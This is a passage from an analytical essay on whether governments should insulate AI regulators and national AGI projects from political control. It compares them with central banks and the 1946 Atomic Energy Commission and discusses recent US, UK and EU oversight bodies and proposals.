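Monetary policy also has a simple goal, since anybody can check whether a central bank has met its inflation target. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) counts at least four meanings of "AI safety", ranging from making systems pursue the goals their builders intended to making products reliable. A regulator told only to keep AI safe would have to choose among them. Ministers could then accuse it, with some justification, of making policy without a mandate.

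Regulators also lack a reliable way to measure success. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that there is no settled science of testing the most advanced models. Models reach the top scores on existing tests, so the tests no longer distinguish between them, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as a company changes its system. They recommend that a regulator certify how companies monitor their models, rather than one version on one day.

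A central bank can compare its forecasts with new inflation figures every month, but an AI regulator that blocks a model never learns what the model would have done. If it approves a dangerous model and nothing happens, it may have been lucky. As with utility regulators, outsiders would struggle to tell whether an AI regulator was careful or captured by the industry, so they would have less reason to trust its independence.

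A central bank that raises interest rates too far can cut them again, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. This gives a state a stronger reason to stop ministers from relaxing its limits even once, but it also makes the regulator's own mistakes more serious. A state could respond by letting ministers overrule the regulator when it approves a model but not when it refuses one. Ministers could still correct an overcautious regulator by changing the law.

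The intelligence agencies complicate the analogy further. A model that can find weaknesses in computer systems is useful to them, and testing it produces information they want to keep secret. An American executive order of June 2026 put the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, in charge of developing a classified way to assess models' cyber capabilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

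Nguyen and colleagues worry that a new regulator could become an offshoot of the intelligence agencies without the usual safeguards, but they also think that shutting those agencies out would leave some dangerous capabilities unexamined. They suggest that a small group with security clearance should advise on tests without writing them, and that the regulator should publish simple ratings while keeping the details secret. Publishing the ratings would preserve some of the publicity that made it harder for British ministers to overrule the Bank of England.

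The case for insulation may still be strong, because politicians are tempted to loosen the limits. But the Federal Reserve's design relies on a goal that can be checked and on regular public evidence, and copying its long terms and separate funding would not provide either.

### The executive order of 2023

The best American example for the political-uncertainty explanation is Executive Order 14110, which nobody insulated. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and it required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *President Donald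 J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the previous administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

This is coalitional drift in its simplest form. The Biden administration would have been safer with a statute, which Trump could not have repealed alone. The most likely reason it did not get one is that it lacked the votes. Republicans controlled the House the whole time the order was in force, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute, a testing body the administration had set up in the Commerce Department, a legal basis, but the full Senate never voted on it. An order was also quicker, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

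The administration could have added some protection without Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a formal rule on reporting by AI companies, but the administration left office before finishing it. If the rule had been finished, a hostile successor would have had to go through the same public procedure to repeal it.

The episode shows that uninsulated policies are vulnerable to a change of government, but it is weak evidence about why governments choose to insulate policies or not. In de Figueiredo's model, a governing group can always insulate its programme if it thinks doing so is worthwhile. Biden's coalition may have wanted to insulate its policies but been unable to, because the veto players who would have protected a statute later also stood in the way of passing it.

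Some of Biden's policy later returned. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's June 2026 order assigns certain tasks similar to those in Biden's. The order focuses on cybersecurity and asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Like the Chilean left with its central bank, the new administration seems to have found part of its rivals' policy useful. A statute might have prevented the interruption, but it might also have preserved mistaken parts of the policy.

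### How far are today's overseers insulated?

The AI Safety Institute outlasted the order that shaped it, but its role changed. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It remains in the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the centre described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator.

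ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) shows how little protects the centre from politicians. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on models. Two former officials say its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Being closer to the president is unlikely to make the centre's findings more independent, though some people think it could bring the centre influence and money.

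In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. This would make the centre harder to close, but would not by itself stop a president from choosing its director or keeping its work from the public.

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the ministry responsible for science and technology, without an act of Parliament. Its budget is about eight times that of the American centre, which receives $10 million a year. The larger budget helps it hire experts, but ministers can change its task or funding in much the same way that they renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

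The European Commission created the EU's AI Office in 2024 as part of its own staff. The office helps the Commission enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. No national government can dismiss the office's head or give it orders, but the office is not independent of the Commission, whose leaders also want to attract AI investment. The Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee wants the new AI office to be a separate agency with its own budget instead of a unit in the enterprise ministry, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026).

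The Federal Trade Commission was once the best protected of the American bodies that oversee AI. It lost its for-cause protection in *Slaughter*, and a few months later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency can evidently investigate powerful companies even when it isn't insulated. But a president who can fire the commissioners can probably get them to end the investigation, so the companies have a reason to lobby the White House.

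| Body | Legal position | Who controls its leaders | Insulation from elected politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Part of the Commerce Department | The administration | Very little |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Created inside a ministry without a statute | Ministers | Very little |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission, enforcing the AI Act | The Commission | Strong against national governments |
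| Federal Trade Commission (United States) | Commission created by statute | The president, who can fire its members | Little since June 2026 |

### What the two explanations make of this

Governments that have sold their utilities usually insulate the regulators, but they keep close control over AI. In the United States, the commitment explanation is that the government has not promised to stop dangerous models, so it has no such promise for insulation to make believable. The investors it wants to attract mostly fear too much regulation. If it later promised the public or China that it would restrain AI, it would have more reason to create a body it could not easily direct.

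The political-uncertainty explanation partly fits the American case. The coalition that wanted the 2023 order had reason to fear its rivals but lacked the votes to protect its policy. The current administration prefers few restraints and has little to gain from a strong regulator that its successors could inherit.

Britain fits Moe and Caldwell's argument about parliamentary systems. The EU resembles the countries in Gilardi's study that had many veto players and gave their agencies less independence. The EU's member governments and Parliament wrote detailed duties into the AI Act and left the Commission to enforce them. Even so, they postponed some of those duties in 2026. Wallsten had described the postponement as a proposal that March.

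These are only four bodies, and a simpler explanation may be enough. All but the Federal Trade Commission are about three years old or younger. Governments wanted expertise quickly, and adding staff to an existing ministry was the easiest way to get it.

The next test may come in the United States. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027 (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), but Trump will still be president and could veto a law he opposes. Members of both parties have also formed a group to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). If they agree before the 2028 presidential election on a regulator whose goal lies between the parties' positions, this would look more like Strausz's bargain to reduce electoral risk than like one party binding the other.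 If Democrats instead wait until they control the government and then insulate a strict regulator shortly before an election they expect to lose, Moe's account will fit better.

### Proposals for an independent AI authority

Recent American proposals have to deal with the Supreme Court's decision that presidents can fire most agency heads. Thomas suggests putting the protected body outside the government and modelling it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Developers of the most advanced models would have to join. The board would have more independent members than industry members. All members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas says the aim is to protect AI policy from "partisan whiplash",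 which is almost exactly the political-uncertainty motive.

The president would keep some influence, because a government supervisor would have to approve the body's rules and could veto candidates for the board. Thomas therefore wants limits on the supervisor's power to edit rules and a right to challenge the supervisor's decisions in court. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that it would not depend on Congress or on a single AI developer.

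In July 2026 Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for a similar body, and the White House was considering a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that its funding was unclear. The September accord was much weaker, although it left open the possibility that the companies' voluntary steps would later become law.

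Nguyen and colleagues worry more about independence from the industry. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid for the credit ratings of their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They want funders outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and companies to pay for shared testing tools and guarantee access to their models.

Other proposals would copy existing public bodies more directly. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the American institute into a permanent, independent regulator because it considers superintelligent AI a threat to national security. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) proposes a seven-member commission with 14-year terms and its own revenue, much like the Federal Reserve Board. But a president could probably fire all seven members unless the Federal Reserve's legal exception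 also covered them.

*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on an online forum, would have governments fund organisations that develop and certify safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A charter like a central bank's would protect these organisations from day-to-day politics. One reason the proposal gives is that rival countries would accept independent oversight more readily. This reason comes closest to the commitment motive, but a charter alone would not let a rival see what a government was building in secret.

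Wallsten thinks it is too early to design a regulator and proposes a research institute instead, with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. An endowment that donors could not take back would protect it, and it would be based away from national capitals. Wallsten argues against housing such research in government because the AI Safety Institute lost its original purpose in less than two years. Politicians would find the proposed institute hard to control, but they would also have little reason to try, since it could not stop anyone from releasing a model.

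## AGI projects not yet built: would a state insulate its own?

A state could also build AGI itself, pay companies to build it under contract, or acquire enough of their shares to direct them. A government that insulates a regulator gives up some freedom to relax limits on AI, but one that insulated its own AGI project would give up control of the technology.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no national government running a leading AI project, though a secret one was possible. The American defence department's Super Intelligence Office is its existing AI office under a new name. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), its job is to get AI tools to the armed forces quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports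 that experts want it to tell the public as much as it did under its old name.

Public ownership of AI companies is under discussion in the United States. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump planned to discuss federal stakes with AI companies. A month later, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, described talks about one such stake. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and argues that the state should take over the companies, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both state control and state ownership.

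### What a government gains by giving up control

Suppose a government has started an AGI project that will mature in a few years. It can run the project through ministers or hand it to an insulated board. Let p be the chance that the government still holds office when the project matures. Controlling AGI then is worth 1 to the government, and having no AGI is worth 0. If its rivals control AGI, the government loses L. The board would serve some of the government's aims whoever was in office, so board control is worth α, which is less than 1.

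If ministers keep the project, the government gets 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. It should therefore insulate the project if

α > p − (1 − p)L

With p = 0.6 and L = 0, the board must be worth more than 0.6. If the government would lose as much under its rivals as it would gain from control, L is 1 and the board need only be worth more than 0.2. A government that fears its rivals therefore has more reason to insulate here, as it does in de Figueiredo's model.

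But controlling the project might raise p. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which might help someone carry out a coup. A government could also benefit legally, for example by running better campaigns or taking credit for an economic boom. If control of the project raises p from 0.6 to 0.95, the board must be worth more than 0.9 even when L is 1.

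| Chance of holding office (p) | Insulate if α exceeds, with L = 0 | With L = 1 | With L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

If the threshold is negative, the government would accept a board that harmed it somewhat, because leaving the project to its rivals would be worse. It might prefer to cancel the project, but cancelling protects the government only if its rivals cannot restart the work after they win.

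The two forces therefore oppose each other, and which is stronger depends largely on when AGI arrives. If an election comes first, the project can do little to help the government win it. The government must also consider that rivals who win might use AGI to stay in power, which makes L larger. If AGI comes first, the government can expect something like the 0.95. Its motive to insulate may disappear as the project approaches success, so a government that waits until the technology works will probably keep control of the project.

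A president and the president's party may also face different odds. Legislators in the governing party might fear that a president with AGI would no longer need them. Their p could then be low while the president's was close to 1, giving them a reason to insulate the project. In the United States the president could veto their bill, so they would do better to act before the president felt secure.

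### When losing parties may not return

In de Figueiredo's model, two groups compete for office indefinitely, and their chances of governing do not depend on which programmes they run. AGI could undermine both assumptions, because a party that loses control of it once might never return to office.

This would also weaken mutual restraint between rivals, which depends on the threat of retaliation. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a group that expects to govern 95% of the time would hold back only if having both programmes was worth more than 95.5% as much to it as having its own alone, so the two groups would have to agree about nearly everything.

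De Figueiredo also assumes that an insulated programme stays insulated. In practice, a statute protects a board because judges enforce it and officials, police and soldiers obey the judges. If AI systems could do much of these people's work, a government could ignore a court order with less worry about who would refuse to help.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme version of this danger. If AGI quickly led to far more capable systems, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice. Other states might still be able to stop it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. How likely a project is to gain this much power depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much of it happens inside one project. Forethought also says that bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch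 up. In that case p would stay close to a party's ordinary electoral chances, and the older theory would apply much better.

### Promises to investors

The commitment explanation may apply as well, since investors in an AGI project have an obvious reason to doubt a government's promises.

Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of creating a company worth $1.5 trillion. If it fails, it is worth nothing. Its expected value is $150 billion, so investors should fund it. But if they think there is an even chance that the state will seize a successful company, the expected value to them falls to $75 billion and they won't invest. They will invest only if they put the chance of seizure below a third.

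The water network's owners faced a small loss every year. Investors in AGI companies, by contrast, would bear all the losses from the companies that fail, since the state has no reason to seize those, but it might seize the one success that was supposed to cover the losses.

Bostrom thinks an AGI company could be more vulnerable than a defence contractor. Contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company might employ few people for its size while making enormous profits and becoming central to national security, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs.

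He proposes a model called open global investment. One or more companies would build AGI under government safety rules, and people and states around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes, ideally in laws and treaties. The companies could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, so that no single government could seize everything. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

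Bostrom also suggests giving foreign states a technical way to shut down American data centres. Each state would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send the data centres regular messages, and they would shut down if they received too few. If nine countries held keys and the minimum was four messages, six countries could stop the data centres by withholding theirs, but five could not. An American president would be unlikely to accept this unless the project badly needed foreign money or cooperation.

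None of these measures requires an insulated agency. The company keeps control, and the measures make it harder or less profitable for the state to take it. A government that wants private investment may therefore protect the companies' property rather than create a board. AI companies have already raised very large sums without most of these protections, which suggests that many investors trust existing property law or expect to profit before any seizure.

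Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, is the kind of policy these investors might fear. According to its published summary, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The president would choose members from names supplied by Congress, and no party could hold more than four seats. The summary includes no fixed terms or protection from dismissal for members.

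*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the commission's independence as a way to take decisions about AI away from a few rich owners. It has little to do with reassuring investors. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. A smaller public stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly discussed, could reassure investors by giving the state some of the profits it might otherwise be tempted to seize, but it would also give the state a financial reason to go easy on the company.

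### Promises to allies

States that expect to fall behind in AI might want an American promise to share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes how a group of democracies could build AGI together, modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four matter because of their role in making chips.

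The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a system or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision. The United States could also block one alone, since the other members would have only 48% of the votes.

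Forethought expects the members to demand such checks because each will fear that the others could leave it powerless. This is the political-uncertainty motive applied to states instead of parties. But the states do not fear one another equally. Suppose that if each country proceeds alone, the United States has an 80% chance of controlling AGI and a smaller ally has a 2% chance. With L = 1, the United States would join a shared project only if it were worth more than 0.6 to it, while the ally would join for anything better than −0.96.

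The countries with the most reason to share control therefore have the least themselves, and they need a way to bring the United States in. They could offer money, researchers and secure chip supplies, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or start a rival project. Forethought accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

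The design also relies on physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to turn the data centres off. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would protect allies better than a vote on a board, which an American government could ignore. They could still fail if that government disabled the switches in its half of the data centres or copied the weights while the model was running.

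The arrangement would be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids deciding now how to govern a world nobody yet understands, but it also postpones the hardest bargain until the United States may need its allies much less. The temporary terms would reassure the allies only if the switches and divided weights still worked when the new negotiations began.

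### Promises to citizens

A government might also promise its citizens not to use AGI against them. The commitment explanation gives less reason to expect this promise to be believable. Investors can withhold money and allies can withhold equipment. Citizens can withhold votes, taxes and labour, but a government with AGI might depend on these less than any earlier government did.

Researchers are a partial exception, because the project needs them before it succeeds. Forethought thinks some of the best American researchers might hesitate to work for a government project and would be more willing to join an international one. Researchers could demand safeguards before joining, but they would lose much of this influence if AI systems took over their research.

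Moe's example of the English kings, whose opponents forced limits on them, may be a better guide than the investors' case. Citizens might also have to seek such limits through legislators and courts, while those bodies still have the power to impose them.

### A safety board for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that if the American government takes direct control of AGI development, Congress should create a civilian-led board of technical experts. The board would make binding decisions about whether the project could train a model with much more computing power than before, and whether staff could use a new model for particular kinds of research.

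Staff would have to show the board that proceeding was safe before training, after its first stage, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. Proceeding would require more than a simple majority of the board. Staff could stop a training run in an emergency, and the board would decide whether it could resume.

The nuclear safety board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are the main models for appointing members of the AGI board. The safety board can only make recommendations, while the NRC can make binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board to have binding powers partly because of what happened in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1945 a committee advising on nuclear policy consulted four physicists but did not make them full members. Their advice was not binding, and many other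 scientists on the project disagreed with them about using the bomb against Japan.

The stated purpose of the AGI board is safety. Project leaders might plan to stop if a model looked dangerous, then continue for fear that another country would overtake them. This is a time inconsistency problem. A board that cared less about the race could make the plan to stop more credible.

Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to technical safety and leaves the danger of concentrated power for other work. The board would not decide how the government used AGI, so the president could still use an approved model for propaganda or surveillance, and an opposition party would gain little protection. In the formula, the government keeps most of the value of control, but the board does not greatly reduce L for whoever loses the next election.

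It would also be easier for a president to defeat than it seemed when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025. After the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, a president could probably fire members who withheld permission. A fixed voting threshold would help only if the project's staff refused to go ahead without approval.

### The Atomic Energy Commission of 1946

The United States has already had to decide who should control a powerful technology that it alone possessed. The army ran the Manhattan Project in such secrecy that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt died.

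In August 1946 Truman signed a law transferring the Manhattan Project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Senate had to confirm its five members, and the president could remove them only for cause. After the first two years, they were to serve staggered five-year terms.

The dispute that produced the commission was mainly about military control, even though the commission looks like an insulated state project. The War Department had supported an earlier bill that would have let officers serve on a part-time commission. Many scientists objected to military control, and Truman's advisers also thought the president would have too little authority over the commission. The final law put a full-time civilian commission in charge of the programme and let a military committee raise objections.

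Truman could remove members of the Atomic Energy Commission only for cause, but he kept control of the main military decisions. The commission needed the president's consent each year to make weapons, and the president could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. In 1949 its scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue.

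The commitment explanation fits some of the facts. The government still needed nuclear scientists, many of whom disliked working under the army. It was also proposing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, and a civilian commission suited that proposal better than a military one.

But the same 1946 law broke a promise to an ally. Roosevelt and British prime minister Winston Churchill had secretly agreed to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. The law stopped most of this cooperation, and few members of Congress knew about the agreement when they passed it. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Any ally relying on private assurances about AGI faces the same serious problem, because a secret promise cannot restrain legislators who don't know about it.

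There is less evidence that Democrats in 1946 wanted to protect nuclear policy from a Republican successor. Truman appointed Republicans such as Lewis Strauss and Sumner Pike to the first commission. Congress also created an 18-seat joint oversight committee and limited each party to ten seats, so the opposition could follow the commission's work.

Party competition became more visible in 1948. The commissioners' first terms were due to expire a few months before a presidential election that Republicans expected to win. Truman nominated the commissioners for the new staggered terms, but the Republican Congress instead extended all the existing terms to June 1950, which would have let a Republican president fill every seat in his second year. Truman unexpectedly won the election. The episode fits the political-uncertainty explanation, except that the opposition tried to keep the commission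 open to change while the government tried to fill seats for longer.

The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is a poor guide to the danger of entrenchment. An atomic bomb could not monitor Truman's opponents or help him win an election, so controlling it hardly changed his chance of staying in office. The case is more relevant to a government whose chance of staying in office, p, is 0.6 than to one whose AGI project has raised p to 0.95. Although control of the bomb did so little to keep him in office, the president kept the power to decide what weapons the commission made.

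### Could an insulated board entrench its creators?

A government could fill an AGI board with loyal supporters on long terms, lose the next election and still have the project run largely as it wished. For that government α would be close to 1, so it might insulate the project even if it expected to stay in power. Its opponents could find the board nearly as bad as having that government in power.

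Long terms at an ordinary regulator raise the same concern, but other institutions can usually outlast or overrule its members. A board that ran an AGI project might become stronger than the institutions meant to check it. Forethought notes that the project's governing board would probably have the final say over how the AI should behave, including when the AI's written principles were unclear or needed changing.

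One reply is to let the board refuse permission without letting it direct the AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse's design mostly does. Such a board could not order an AI system to attack anyone, but members chosen by one party could still approve that party's models and block the next government's. Requiring members to be experts does not solve this problem, because researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas in the field. A government could find qualified people on several sides and appoint only those it liked.

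The law could also reserve seats for the opposition and require some of its members' votes. A party cap alone would not be enough. In March 2025 the White House press secretary answered "No" when asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to independent commissions (The Washington Times, 2025). Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* warns that when these bodies lose their independence, one party or even one official may control them. The American constitution does not let Congress appoint such officials. Sanders's bill partly gets around this by having Congress supply the names, but the president could still refuse to choose any of them.

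Short first terms would limit the advantage of appointing the first board. They might also expire just as AGI arrived, and whoever held office then could replace the whole board. Staggered terms would reduce this risk but would let the first government's choices last longer.

Bostrom prefers to divide power between a company and the state, so that each can obstruct the other. He thinks property law and corporate rules are more reliable than a new, untested institution. Forethought replies that corporate boards were never meant to govern political power, and that the state would probably take over a private project once it became powerful enough. If Forethought is right about a takeover, Bostrom's investors have good reason to fear expropriation, and the company would not remain a separate check for long.

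The objection is strongest against a board that runs the project and whose members were all chosen by one party. It is much weaker against a board that can only halt work and needs votes from both parties to let the work continue. But the second kind would give a government less of what it wants from AGI, so a government confident of keeping power would have less reason to create it.

### Signs of the motive

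As with other agencies, the timing would suggest the motive. A government that set up a board before outsiders contributed money or equipment would probably be trying to assure them of its commitment, while fear of rivals would be the likelier motive if it did so shortly before an election it expected to lose. If it promised to insulate the project only once AGI had been achieved, it would keep control during the period when control was most useful for entrenching itself.

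Opposition support would be weaker evidence of a fair board than it seems. If the government's p is 0.6 and L = 1 for both parties, the opposition expects −0.2 without a board and can hold out for a reasonably fair one. If p rises to 0.95, it expects −0.9 and might vote for almost any board. Its support would therefore be stronger evidence if it came early, while both parties had a realistic chance of controlling the project.

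A government's first appointments would probably reveal more than its speeches about why it had insulated an AGI project. A government that feared its rivals or wanted to entrench itself might want its own supporters in office for as long as possible. A government that wanted allies or citizens to believe its promises would have reason to give them or the opposition some real influence over those appointments. It could also let the next government fill some seats, which would be a sacrifice if it expected to lose power.

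The law would also have to specify who could bypass the board in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt training immediately, which adds a safeguard. Letting the president restart training or deploy a model without the board would weaken the board's check, because a president could describe almost any advance by a rival state as an emergency. A government that wanted people to rely on its restraint could let the president stop the project without the board but require the board's consent to restart it.
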